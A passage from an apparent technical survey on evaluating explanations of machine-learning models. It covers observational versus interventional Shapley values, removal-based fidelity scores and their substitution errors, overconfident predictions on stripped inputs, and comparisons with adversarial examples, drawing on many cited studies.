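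The same arithmetic applies to the bird models if half the photographs show birds among leaves and the other half show neither birds nor leaves. Each cell below gives the Shapley value of the body, then that of the background.

| How absent parts are filled in | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observational | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Interventional, from other photographs | 0, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50, 0 |
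| Grey patches | 0, 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0, 0 |

The observational method cannot distinguish between the models. The interventional method describes each one correctly if the splices leave no grey patches, but it requires running the models on pictures that never occur, such as a bird's body on a background without leaves. Grey patches also produce such pictures, and using them fails for model 3.

Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional method is right in principle. An intervention sets some inputs by hand and leaves the others as they were, and one can predict its effect without knowing how the features cause one another in the outside world. Frye and colleagues reply that the resulting inputs take the model outside its "domain of validity", where it has not been trained. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for the observational method, similarly argues that a model's output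 at implausible combinations of features has little practical relevance. Covert and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that observational filling is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

Frye and colleagues support their side with an experiment on census data. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on the person's sex. The two networks made the same prediction for 98.5 per cent of the data. The fine-tuned network's interventional Shapley value for sex, averaged over the dataset, was zero, while the observational values were similar for both networks. Frye and colleagues conclude that interventional explanations can hide a bias. A defender of interventional explanations can answer that both results are accurate, because the fine-tuned network no longer responds to the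 sex feature itself but can reach nearly the same predictions through features correlated with sex. A programmer checking which inputs the network uses needs the interventional result, while an auditor looking for discrimination needs the observational one.

The outlier experiment has a common weakness of tests on synthetic data. It defines correctness by how Frye and colleagues generated the points, but the forest may also have relied on other features.

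Chen and colleagues argue that neither method is better in general. To show when being true to the model matters, they trained a logistic regression on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to the average one after another, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The interventional ranking produced a much larger fall. This follows almost directly from the algebra, because in a linear model a feature's interventional Shapley value is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the log-odds fall when the feature is set to its average. The test is in effect a removal score with the dataset mean as the replacement value, so it shares its assumptions with the interventional explainer. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground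 Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) warns against this kind of overlap. A linear model also behaves the same way everywhere, so the experiment could not have revealed the problem that concerns Frye and colleagues.

Chen and colleagues illustrated truth to the data with gene activity measured in leukaemia patients. They simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise, and fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick a few genes from a correlated group and leave out the others. Observational Shapley values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional ones did. Sharing credit among correlated genes helps a biologist looking for candidates to test, who does not care which gene the Lasso happened to pick. But changing the model worked about as well. With an Elastic Net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes,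 interventional values also recovered more of the true genes. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, whereas preparing the observational calculation took six hours.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless think truth to the model is the better choice for most uses of explainable AI. The dispute has continued, and in July 2026 *Local Additive Feature Attribution* set out both positions and recommended that every paper state which Shapley value it computes.

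A removal score is an interventional test because the evaluator overwrites a feature without regard to the others. When features are strongly correlated, grading explanations for truth to the model requires unusual inputs, which risk substitution errors. Rawal and colleagues want to avoid that risk, and one of their principles is that a grade should not change when only the model's behaviour away from the data changes. But if birds and leaves always occur together, the three bird models differ only away from the data. Under this principle, an explainer that names only the body must get the same grade for all three, although it is wrong about model 1 and right about model 3.

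The conflict eases when the correlation is imperfect. An evaluator who has ordinary photographs of a bird on a pavement and of leaves without a bird can use them to tell the three models apart before greying anything.

### Tracing an output or understanding the world

How stable an explanation should be also depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argued that someone debugging a model needs to see even the unstable background noise the model uses, whereas someone studying the phenomenon behind the data does not. A poor continuity score caused by reporting this noise therefore counts against the explainer only when the explanation is meant for studying the phenomenon.

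Hancox-Li develops the second half of this answer by distinguishing two kinds of explanation. The first covers only how a model turns an input into an output, while the second should also show how the model captures real patterns in the world. Hancox-Li argues that for the second kind, robustness is evidence that the pattern is real. Robustness here has a broader meaning than in the continuity score. An explanation is robust if several at least partly independent methods all lead to it, and surviving a small change in the input is one example.

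Robustness in this sense is valuable partly because measurements contain errors. If a tiny change in a recorded value overturns the explanation, the explanation may rest on the error. Another reason is that several independent methods are unlikely to all go wrong together, even if each is fairly unreliable. To use invented numbers, a single method with three steps that each fail 5 per cent of the time goes wrong about 14 per cent of the time, while three independent methods that each go wrong 20 per cent of the time all go wrong together in only 0.8 per cent of cases.

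The second reason depends on how independent the methods are, which Hancox-Li admits is complicated. If LIME and SHAP both use grey patches on model 3, both indicate that neither the body nor the background matters, and both are wrong for the same reason. Schuster and Boge likewise hold that agreement among methods is not enough, and that each method must first meet their criterion by itself. They accept that even then, consistency does not guarantee correctness.

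Hancox-Li disagrees with Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola about debugging. An unstable explanation can help a developer check that the model's arithmetic works as expected. But developers usually also want to improve the model by choosing better features or collecting other kinds of data. To do that, they need to know which patterns are real.

Instability can also appear between models. In the Rashomon effect, many models fit the same data about equally well but work differently inside, as the three bird models do. Hancox-Li cites a study by Dong and Rudin of data on reoffending, in which equally accurate models that gave more importance to race gave less to criminal history. A faithful explanation of any one of these models would be a poor guide to the data. The effect also creates a moral hazard, because an organisation could choose whichever model has the most acceptable explanation.

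Chen and colleagues and Hancox-Li both consider rejected loan applicants. Chen and colleagues assume that applicants want to know what they would have to change, so only the lender's model matters. Hancox-Li instead expects applicants to take the explanation as a justification, which should rest on real patterns, such as the tendency of people who repaid earlier loans to repay later ones.

Suppose a model refuses an application, and a small correction to the applicant's recorded income changes the explanation completely but not the refusal. Both explanations may be faithful to an erratic model. If so, each correctly describes what the model did, and the explainer does not deserve its poor continuity score. But neither is a good justification for the refusal, and the applicant has no reason to care whether the instability began in the explainer or in the model.

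## Confident predictions after features are removed

Rahnama's argument depends on real networks behaving somewhat like model 3, which still outputs "bird" after a grey patch has covered the bird's body. Networks often stay confident on inputs that have lost most of their content. Researchers had documented this in text and image classifiers by 2018, and a similar pattern was found in 2026 in large models that answer questions about pictures. This confidence is hard to interpret, because a network that really relies on one word or a few pixels will also stay confident when everything else is gone.

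### Why a stripped input can get a confident answer

Most classifiers cannot abstain. The network computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If the classes are "indigo bunting", "jay" and "goldfinch", a completely grey picture still gets three probabilities. These are all one third only if the three logits are equal. A class whose logit is 5 higher than the other two gets a probability of 98.7 per cent, whether or not the picture contains any evidence for it.

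Ordinary training does not make the logits similar on a grey picture. The usual loss penalises a network for giving the right label a low probability on a training example. If the training set contains no stripped inputs, two networks that differ only on stripped inputs have the same loss. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about models that take a picture and a question and reply in text. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) describes an extreme case. Suppose someone trains the language model BERT to label single words as positive or negative, then "removes" each word by replacing it with a mask token. Every removal produces the same input, so every attribution depends on the model's output for the mask token. The sentiment data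 does not constrain that output, which depends largely on the model's starting point and training settings.

The replacement value can also act as evidence. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) trained a vision transformer, a common type of image network, to detect brain tumours in MRI scans. In one example, it correctly outputs "tumour" for the whole scan but "healthy" once black patches cover irrelevant areas, although the tumour is still visible. They call this missingness bias and measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after random removal. The shift towards "healthy" persisted when they avoided removing the central patches, where tumours were most likely to be, so hidden tumours are unlikely to explain all of it. They also reduced the bias in a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and in a tree-based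 model of medical tables, so it is not limited to images.

### Far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a large family whose units replace negative numbers with zero, almost always become confident if the input is extreme enough. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

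The proof multiplies an input x by a growing number α. Because the regions are convex and finite in number, αx eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows, so the gap between the fastest-growing logit and the others widens, and the probability of its class approaches 1. For example, if the two logits in the final region are 3α and 2α, the leading class has a probability of 73 per cent at α = 1 and 99.3 per cent at α = 5.

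The theorem assumes that no region gives two classes the same linear function, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak requirement, and it holds for almost all directions. It also assumes that the input can grow without limit, but pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. It applies even less to the removal score, because overwriting features with zeros shortens the input vector, while the theorem is about lengthening it.

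Their experiments are more relevant. They gave the networks smoothed noise within the normal range of pixel values. A ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gave its top class an average probability of 94.9 per cent on real test photographs and 82.5 per cent on noise. For a network trained on handwritten digits, the averages were 99.1 and 46.3 per cent. Confidence on meaningless inputs therefore varies a lot between networks, even when they all use ReLU units.

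Networks can be designed to avoid high confidence far from the training data. Hein and colleagues show that radial basis function networks, whose logits depend on the distance to the training points, give all classes nearly equal probabilities when those points are all far away. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) achieves a related guarantee for ordinary networks by adding an extra class.

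### Questions cut to a word or two

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) removed words from inputs one at a time for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. At each step, they chose among the words that a gradient calculation rated least important. They used three tasks: finding the answer to a question in a paragraph (SQuAD), deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI), and answering a question about a picture (VQA). They shortened only the question or the second sentence and left the paragraph, first sentence or picture intact.

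Most inputs shrank to a few words with little loss of confidence. One SQuAD question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in its correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. For each task, Feng and colleagues then gave crowd workers 200 examples that the models had answered correctly.

| Task | Average words left | People's accuracy on full text (%) | People's accuracy on shortened text (%) |
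|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1, a measure of overlap) | 2.27 | 80.58 | 31.72 |
| SNLI, second sentence follows | 1.50 for all SNLI | 76.40 | 27.66 |
| SNLI, neither | | 55.40 | 52.66 |
| SNLI, contradiction | | 76.20 | 60.60 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 76.11 | 40.60 |

People did much worse on the shortened text, except when the right answer was "neither". Feng and colleagues conclude that the models are overconfident because nobody trained them to lower their confidence on such fragments. The human results support this only indirectly, since the model may use a pattern in the fragment that people don't notice. The SQuAD model also still had the whole paragraph, which may contain only one phrase that looks like an answer.

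An example from Feng and colleagues shows how to tell the two explanations apart. A paragraph states that the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford, and the question asks where the Broncos practised. Deleting "Broncos" from the question barely changes the model's answer or confidence, so an explainer that deletes one word at a time would give it almost no importance. Feng and colleagues argue that this is the model's failure, not the explainer's. An evaluator could check by replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers", which still leaves an ordinary question. If the answer changes to San Jose State, the model uses the team's name, and its confidence without the name is misleading. If the answer is still Stanford, the model doesn't use the name, and the explainer is right to give it no importance.

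Another result suggests that the task didn't require all of this confidence. When Feng and colleagues trained the models further to be unsure about the fragments, accuracy on ordinary examples barely changed, but the average length of the shortened SQuAD questions rose from 2.27 to 4.97 words. However, the experiment doesn't show how confident the models would be after a typical removal, because the procedure searched for fragments that preserved the prediction.

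### Five per cent of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, ran a similar search on images. They took a CIFAR-10 photograph and repeatedly masked the pixel whose removal least reduced the network's confidence in its prediction, until 5 per cent of the pixels (about 51 of 1,024) were left. They masked each pixel by setting it to the dataset's mean value.

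A ResNet20 network classified these remnants with 92.48 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.52 per cent for full photographs, and was on average 3.5 percentage points more confident. Four people who classified 100 of the remnants got 19.2 per cent right on average, compared with roughly 94 per cent for people who see full photographs. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network needed an average of about 9 per cent of a photograph to reach 90 per cent confidence, and those pixels were often outside the object, such as in the sky around a traffic light.

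Carter and colleagues argue that the networks have learned real patterns in the data that look like nonsense to people. To test this, they trained new networks only on the remnants. A new ResNet20 classified remnants of unseen photographs with 92.49 per cent accuracy, while one trained on a random 5 per cent of each photograph's pixels reached 50.25 per cent.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The original network's prediction determined which pixels were kept, so the choice of pixels may have passed that prediction on to the new network. Carter and colleagues selected pixels using the predicted class rather than the true one, to avoid giving away the true labels of misclassified photographs, but the two classes are usually the same when the network is usually right.

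Their other results also point to an unreliable oracle. One ResNet18 network classified its own remnants with 94.8 per cent accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained separately on the same data, was only 25.8 per cent accurate on them. Carter and colleagues take this to mean that different networks rely on different patterns. It could also mean that the search found quirks in how the first network responds to mostly blank images. Two versions of the search found different sets of pixels that were sufficient for the prediction, so even a sufficient remnant may not be what the network relied on in the full photograph.

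On the random remnants, the ordinary ResNet20 makes the opposite error and underuses the information available. It got only 9.98 per cent of them right, no better than guessing among ten classes, while the network trained on random remnants got 50.25 per cent right. The ordinary network can therefore err in either direction on sets of pixels of the same size.

### Reading comprehension without the question

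Ju and colleagues provide better evidence of a model that relies on little of its input. They trained BERT on RACE, a dataset in which each item has a document, a question and several possible answers. The model got 65.7 per cent of the development set right. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the model kept its answer in 64.0 per cent of cases. It did so in 68.4 per cent of the cases it had originally got right and 55.4 per cent of those it had got wrong. In most of the unchanged cases, its confidence fell by less than 0.1.

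Ju and colleagues did not search for questions that the model could do without, and they left the document and the options unchanged. The model can often choose well from those alone, because an option that contradicts the document is unlikely to be correct whatever the question is. If it chose this way, its confidence accurately reflected how little it needed the question. But an unchanged answer does not prove that the model ignored the question when it had one. Like model 2, it may have had two sources of evidence, each sufficient on its own.

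Newer models may also do well on incomplete inputs by guessing what was removed. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 large language models only the answer options from multiple-choice tests. All of them did well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7 per cent on ARC, a test of grade-school science. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes used superficial cues, such as picking the "messiest" number, but they also often guessed the missing question and answered it. On ARC, the guessed question matched the real one in 83 per cent of cases where the final answer was correct and 9 per cent where it was wrong. Balepur and colleagues treat the written reasoning as soft evidence, since it may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

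If a model does work this way, it may rely heavily on the question when it has one and reconstruct it when it doesn't. An explainer that ranked the question highly would be right, but blanking the question's words would hardly change the output because the model would still have the information they carried.

### Missing pictures in current models

The networks that Feng, Carter and Ju studied are now old, but current vision-language models behave the same way. These models reply in free text and can decline to answer, so the lack of an option to abstain no longer explains the behaviour.

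Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, asked models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 about pictures without supplying the pictures. On average the models confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time. On six standard benchmarks, four leading models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy without the pictures.

Much of that accuracy may come from clues in the text. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average on held-out questions. But text clues don't fully explain the accuracy, because it fell markedly when the prompt stated that the picture was missing and asked for a guess. The same evidence was missing with or without that statement, so the result of removing a picture depends partly on how the evaluator presents its absence.

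*OneScene-Bench* (2026) counted explicit refusals when the pictures were missing and found large differences between models and tasks. Three models never refused. A fourth, Gemma-4-31B, refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial relations but only 21 of 700 about counting. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) replaced pictures with detailed written descriptions, and LLaVA became severely overconfident. Generating a new picture from the same description partly corrected this, which suggests that lost information was not the only cause.

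*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) comes closest to a removal score, because it removes one essential part of an object and leaves the rest of the picture. Nine deployed models answered 94.2 to 99.8 per cent of questions about the original pictures correctly. On the 452 edited pictures, they recognised in only 39.6 to 70.1 per cent of cases that the part was not visible, with Gemini 3.8 Flash doing best.

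Ahmed and colleagues tested the effect of training directly. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, answered 72.4 per cent of questions about blank pictures as if it could see the evidence. After further training on ordinary pictures and questions only, the figure rose to 100 per cent. When they added blank pictures to the training data, with a refusal as the target answer, the figure fell to zero, but the model still answered 91.6 per cent of questions paired with a wrong picture of the same general kind. An automated judge counted these answers, and a comparison with human labels showed that it tended to overcount them.

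Hein and colleagues had seen a similar pattern with noise. They trained their CIFAR-10 network to give low-confidence predictions on noise, which reduced its average confidence there to 10 per cent, the lowest possible with ten classes. On photographs from a different dataset, CIFAR-100, its confidence fell only from 76.4 to 76.1 per cent.

Ahmed and colleagues also prove that ignoring the picture need not cost a model much in training. The lowest possible loss for a model that ignores the picture V exceeds the lowest possible loss for one that uses it by

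I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V).

H measures uncertainty about the answer A, so the difference is how much the picture reduces that uncertainty once the question Q is known. If the questions alone nearly determine the answers, the difference is close to zero.

### Errors in both directions

The previous section's subset extension F gives a way to separate the fair part of a removal score from the error. Let S be the set of features left after the removal, and ignore the division by the size of the alteration. Then

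f(x) − f(x′) = [f(x) − F(S)] + [F(S) − f(x′)].

The first bracket is the drop the evaluator wanted to measure, and the second is the substitution error. Suppose the bunting probability starts at 0.90 and would be 0.30 without the information from the body, so the fair drop is 0.60. If the network still outputs 0.85 for the greyed picture, the measured drop is only 0.05, because the substitution error is −0.55. An explainer that correctly ranked the body first then gets a poor score. If the replacement value counts as evidence against the bunting, the error is positive and the score is too high.

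A single bias can cause both errors. In the tumour example, black patches pushed the model towards "healthy". On a scan with a tumour, covering an irrelevant area lowers the probability of "tumour", so an explainer that wrongly ranked that area first gets a better score. On a healthy scan, the same bias keeps the probability of "healthy" high even when the patches cover the evidence for it, so a correct explainer gets a worse score. Such errors can change the ranking of explainers only if their size depends on which features the evaluator removes.

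Hase and colleagues found signs of inflated scores in text classifiers. On SNLI, LIME's sufficiency score, for which lower is better, was 20.00 percentage points. A method that tried random sets of words and kept the best scored −1.54, meaning BERT was more confident on the chosen fragments than on the full text. When the researchers also trained BERT on stripped texts, the random search's score worsened to 15.38 and LIME's to 27.08. Sufficiency changed much less on the other datasets. Hase and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find words that push the model's confidence to an extreme. However, the retrained BERT is a different model and may need more words for its predictions.

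In *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022) used a random ranking of words to examine the same problem. They trained BERT on one kind of review and tested it on others. For a model trained on IMDB film reviews, the random ranking's comprehensiveness score (higher is better) was 0.16 on IMDB but 0.27 on short film-review sentences. For a model trained on reviews of musical instruments and tested on grocery reviews, the random ranking scored 0.27, as high as or higher than three of the five real explainers. But the best explainer, which weights the model's attention scores by their gradients, scored 0.51 there and beat the random ranking in every test. Chrysostomou and Aletras recommend always reporting a random ranking, so that readers can see how much of an explainer's score a random ranking would also get.

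### Changing the replacement rule changes the winner

In the 2021 experiment in which Ju and colleagues made each of three explainers win in turn, the black-box model was a BERT network that classified the sentiment of film-review sentences with 86.4 per cent accuracy. The explainers work as follows:

- Leave-one-out deletes a word and records how far the model's output moves.
- Marg replaces the word with others that BERT considers likely in its place, and averages the outputs.
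- HEDGE scores a span of text by covering the other words with padding, a filler that carries no meaning, and checking how firmly the model still predicts its label.

Each explainer received two scores, the average change in probability and the area under the probability curve. Two versions of the test removed words, one by deleting them and the other by replacing them with words sampled from BERT's suggestions. A third version put padding over the words that each explainer rated *unimportant*. In the table, an upward arrow means higher is better, and bold marks the best value in each column.

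| Explainer | Delete: average drop ↑ | Delete: area ↓ | Replace: average drop ↑ | Replace: area ↓ | Pad unimportant words: average measure ↑ | Pad unimportant words: area ↑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | **0.526** | 0.378 | 0.666 | 0.935 | 0.896 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.638 | 0.324 | 0.702 | **0.978** | **0.984** |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.588 | **0.391** | **0.617** | 0.928 | 0.874 |

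Each explainer outscores the others when the test alters the text the same way that explainer does. Ju and colleagues point out that a removal score is itself an attribution method. If the evaluator deletes a single word, the score is that word's leave-one-out attribution, so no other explainer can beat leave-one-out. The test then measures how closely the other explainers agree with leave-one-out.

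Deletion and replacement give the cleanest comparison because only the rule differs. Leave-one-out wins clearly under deletion, but under replacement Marg leads by only 0.013 in average drop. HEDGE's win in the padding test is less informative about the replacement rule, because that test also changes which words the evaluator alters. HEDGE came last in the other four columns.

The choice of rule also affects the model's accuracy. When Hase and colleagues replaced the same randomly chosen words with zero vectors instead of mask tokens, BERT's accuracy on this kind of sentiment task was up to 10.45 percentage points lower. An evaluator who reports results under only one rule therefore can't tell whether the top-scoring explainer describes the model best or merely suits the rule.

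## The comparison with adversarial examples

Rahnama supports the claim that a model can be confidently wrong about an altered input by calling such errors "similar to the case of adversarial examples". An *adversarial example* is usually an input that someone has changed very slightly so that a model mislabels it. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) define it by three conditions: the model f labels the original input x correctly, the altered input x\* lies within a small distance ε of x, and f(x\*) differs from f(x). The definition assumes that such a small change doesn't change the true label. They also give a broader definition, which covers any input that someone designs to make a model fail.

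Rahnama uses half a sentence to make only the point that a model can be confidently wrong about both greyed photographs and adversarial examples, and does not claim that the photographs are adversarial examples. The comparison supports the premise that confident errors are possible, but it is poor evidence of how often they occur when an evaluator removes features.

### What carries over to removed features

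Given either an adversarial example or an image with part of it removed, a model can assign a wrong answer as high a probability as a correct one. Its output can also depend on things that people ignore, such as a faint texture or the sharp edge of a grey patch. However, the evaluator of a removal score can see that a photograph with a grey hole in it is unusual, while the victim of an adversarial example gets no such warning.

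Adversarial examples come from searching for alterations that fool a network. A search may find such an alteration even if only one in a million works, whereas an evaluator who greys out a few superpixels will almost certainly miss it. The evaluator's change is also large and is meant to remove content.

An adversarial example usually changes a model's label without changing what the picture shows. In the bird example, the model keeps its label even though the bird's body has been greyed out. Tramèr and colleagues study this opposite failure under the name "invariance adversarial examples". In one, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but some models still classify it as a 3. Their definition requires the change to be small and the altered input to have a true label, so it excludes pictures that nobody could label. The greyed photograph may have no true label, or may still show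 a bird, so it does not clearly fit this definition either.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to how much content it removes. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, which changed the picture by a Euclidean distance of 19. Random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch visible. The removal score divides by the size of the change, but this does not correct for how much information the change removed.

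### Masks that exploit the network

The comparison is much closer when the explainer itself searches for the alteration. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, explain a prediction by finding the smallest region whose deletion makes the class probability collapse. Their mask m gives each pixel a value between 0 (fully deleted) and 1 (kept), and an optimiser minimises

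λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x; m)).

Φ(x; m) is the masked picture and f_c is the model's probability for class c. The first term penalizes deleting pixels, with weight λ. The replacement value is a constant colour, random noise or a blur.

Minimising this formula directly often produced masks that exploited quirks of the network. The mask for a photograph of a cup added fine swirls along the rim, and the mask for a photograph of a pole put sharp, unnatural marks in the sky but left the pole unchanged. In both cases GoogLeNet, the image classifier under study, no longer recognised the picture. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) warns of the same problem in explanations of brain scans.

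These masks fall between ordinary removal and an attack. The optimiser can use any change that lowers the network's output, as an attacker would, though nobody intends to fool the network. Fong and Vedaldi describe the usual way of making adversarial examples as a "complementary optimization procedure" to their own. Such a mask would get a very high removal score if the score used the same replacement value, because the mask was already optimised for nearly the same quantity.

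Fong and Vedaldi added two safeguards. They shifted the mask by small random amounts during the search, so that its effect could not depend on exact alignment with the pixels. They also built the mask from a coarse grid, 28 by 28 for GoogLeNet, and penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring values. To test the masks, they simplified them further and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet photographs with each of the three replacement values. The class probability fell quickly with all three, so the effect did not depend on fine patterns or on one replacement value. But all three replacements produce unusual pictures, which may still account for some of the fall.

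A smooth mask cannot show fine detail, even when the network relies on it. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) describes the masks from a later version of the method as extremely smooth. Fong and Vedaldi accept that the quirks are part of the network's behaviour but want to explain how it behaves under normal conditions.

Their method also shows that adversarial changes to a photograph can be detected even when people can't see them. Masks for adversarial photographs looked abnormal, and a classifier trained on the masks distinguished adversarial from clean photographs with 93.6 per cent accuracy. The test covered only one kind of attack.

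### Small changes that move the attribution

Ghorbani and colleagues looked for small changes to an image that would alter the explanation without changing the prediction. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, labelled correctly. They explained its predictions with gradient maps, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares the activity of the network's units with their activity on a reference input.

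The label never changed, and the network's confidence did not change significantly. For all three explainers, even moving every pixel value up or down at random by 8 (on a scale of 0 to 255) left fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels in the top 1,000 on average. Changes found by a search were far more disruptive, although integrated gradients was affected least. In one photograph of a truck, a search moved the highlighted area to a cloud above the truck.

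The figure for random changes makes the maps look less stable than they are. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, 1,000 pixels are about 2 per cent of the total, and pixels with nearly equal values can enter and leave that group while the map looks much the same. Ghorbani and colleagues report that random changes did not substantially alter the maps' overall shape, although the searched changes did.

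Ghorbani and colleagues found that the problem extends beyond attributions to influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training examples that affected it most. Their network separated roses from sunflowers with 97.5 per cent accuracy. After a change of the same size to the input picture, found by search, on average only two of the five most influential training pictures were still in the top five. In one case the network became more confident in correctly labelling a sunflower, but the most influential training pictures changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

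Ghorbani and colleagues blame the network, not the explainers. In their view, gradient maps are correct both before and after the change, but the network's sensitivities change a lot over a short distance. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (Chang and Lipson, 2019) describes the same experiment but warns readers not to trust results based on "fragile interpretation methods". The measurements are compatible with either description, so they can't be used to determine whether the network or the explainer is at fault.

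Chang and Lipson also explain how an attribution can change while the label stays the same. An ordinary adversarial change pushes an input across the decision boundary, whereas a change aimed at the explanation moves it along the boundary. Ghorbani and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, where the direction that most changed the explanation tended to be nearly perpendicular to the one that most changed the prediction.

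### Whether the model's reasoning changed

Ju and colleagues objected that the model's reasoning may have changed between the two inputs. To test this, they needed to see what a model was using without relying on the disputed explainers, so they built a model in two parts. An extractor selects some of the words in a sentence, and a classifier sees only those words. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the extractor selected about 20 per cent of the words, and the whole model was 85.6 per cent accurate.

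They then replaced a few words in each sentence, keeping its meaning similar and the predicted label the same, and searched for versions in which the extractor chose different words. They counted synonyms as the same word.

| Share of words they could change | Average overlap of selected words (F1, where 1 is identical) | Cases with no selected word in common |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.32 | 31.8 per cent |
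| 20 per cent | 0.18 | 50.5 per cent |

When the two selections have no word in common, the classifier has based the same label on entirely different evidence. An explainer that gave both sentences the same attribution would be wrong about at least one of them. Ju and colleagues also found a higher overlap at 10 per cent on MNLI, which poses the same task as SNLI, with values of 0.43 and 0.52 on the two test sets.

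However, this model was built for the experiment. SST-2 sentences average about 19 words, so the classifier receives only about four, and a small change in how the extractor ranks words can replace them all. An ordinary network can use every word, so its reliance on each word may shift more gradually. The experiment also searched for the worst case. It therefore shows that a model's reasoning can change while its label stays the same, but not how often this happens in the networks that evaluators normally test.

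Tang, Chen and Ji (2022), in *Identifying the Source of Vulnerability in Explanation Discrepancy*, tried to keep the model out of the test. They left the text unchanged, added random noise to the model's output probabilities, rescaled them to sum to 1, and ran LIME and two methods that estimate Shapley values. Noise in the text made the word rankings less and less similar to the originals, but noise in the probabilities left the similarity unchanged at every noise level. They conclude that the model is probably the main source of unstable explanations.

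The second result may follow from the arithmetic. The formula that Tang and colleagues give has one noise value per class. If every altered copy that LIME uses gets the same noise values, a probability p becomes

(p + a) / (1 + b),

where a is the noise for that class and b is the sum of the noise over all classes. This multiplies every word's coefficient by the same number, 1 / (1 + b). As long as that number is positive, the ranking cannot change, however unstable the explainer is. The test would also miss instability that comes from LIME's random choice of altered copies, which, as Bove and colleagues note, is what most proposed repairs to such explainers address.

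Ju and colleagues suggest making continuity tests fairer by leaving out predictions with low confidence and by using models trained to resist adversarial examples. The first would not have excluded the photographs that Ghorbani and colleagues altered, since the network stayed about as confident as before. The second can produce a model that keeps its label when the content has really changed, which is what Rahnama means by an inaccurate oracle. Tramèr and colleagues examined a network for handwritten digits that was proven to keep the correct original label for 87 per cent of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. They then altered digits within that limit so that people would read them as different digits. The network agreed with the human readers on 60 per cent of the digits altered automatically and only 12 per cent of those altered by hand.

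### Patterns that people do not see

So far the comparison has treated the model's response to an adversarial example as a plain mistake. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the response often reflects real patterns in the data. For them a feature is any function h that turns an input into a number, and the label y is +1 or −1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

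E[y · h(x)] > 0.

It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average after someone has made the worst permitted small change δ to every input:

E[min over δ of y · h(x + δ)] > 0.

Suppose a faint texture has an average agreement of 0.3 with the label, and an imperceptible change can lower that agreement by 0.5. The worst-case average is −0.2, so the texture is useful but not robust. Ordinary training still rewards a network for using it.

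To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues made slight changes to CIFAR-10 training photographs so that a network assigned each one to a different class, then relabelled each photograph with that class. A photograph of a dog that the network now classified as a cat still looked like a dog but was labelled "cat". They trained new networks on these photographs alone and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

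| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs and labels | 95.3 per cent |
| Altered photographs, new class chosen at random | 63.3 per cent |
| Altered photographs, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7 per cent |

Guessing would give 10 per cent. The last row is the most convincing, because everything a person can see in its training photographs points to the wrong class. A network that had learned from the visible content would have done worse than chance on the test.

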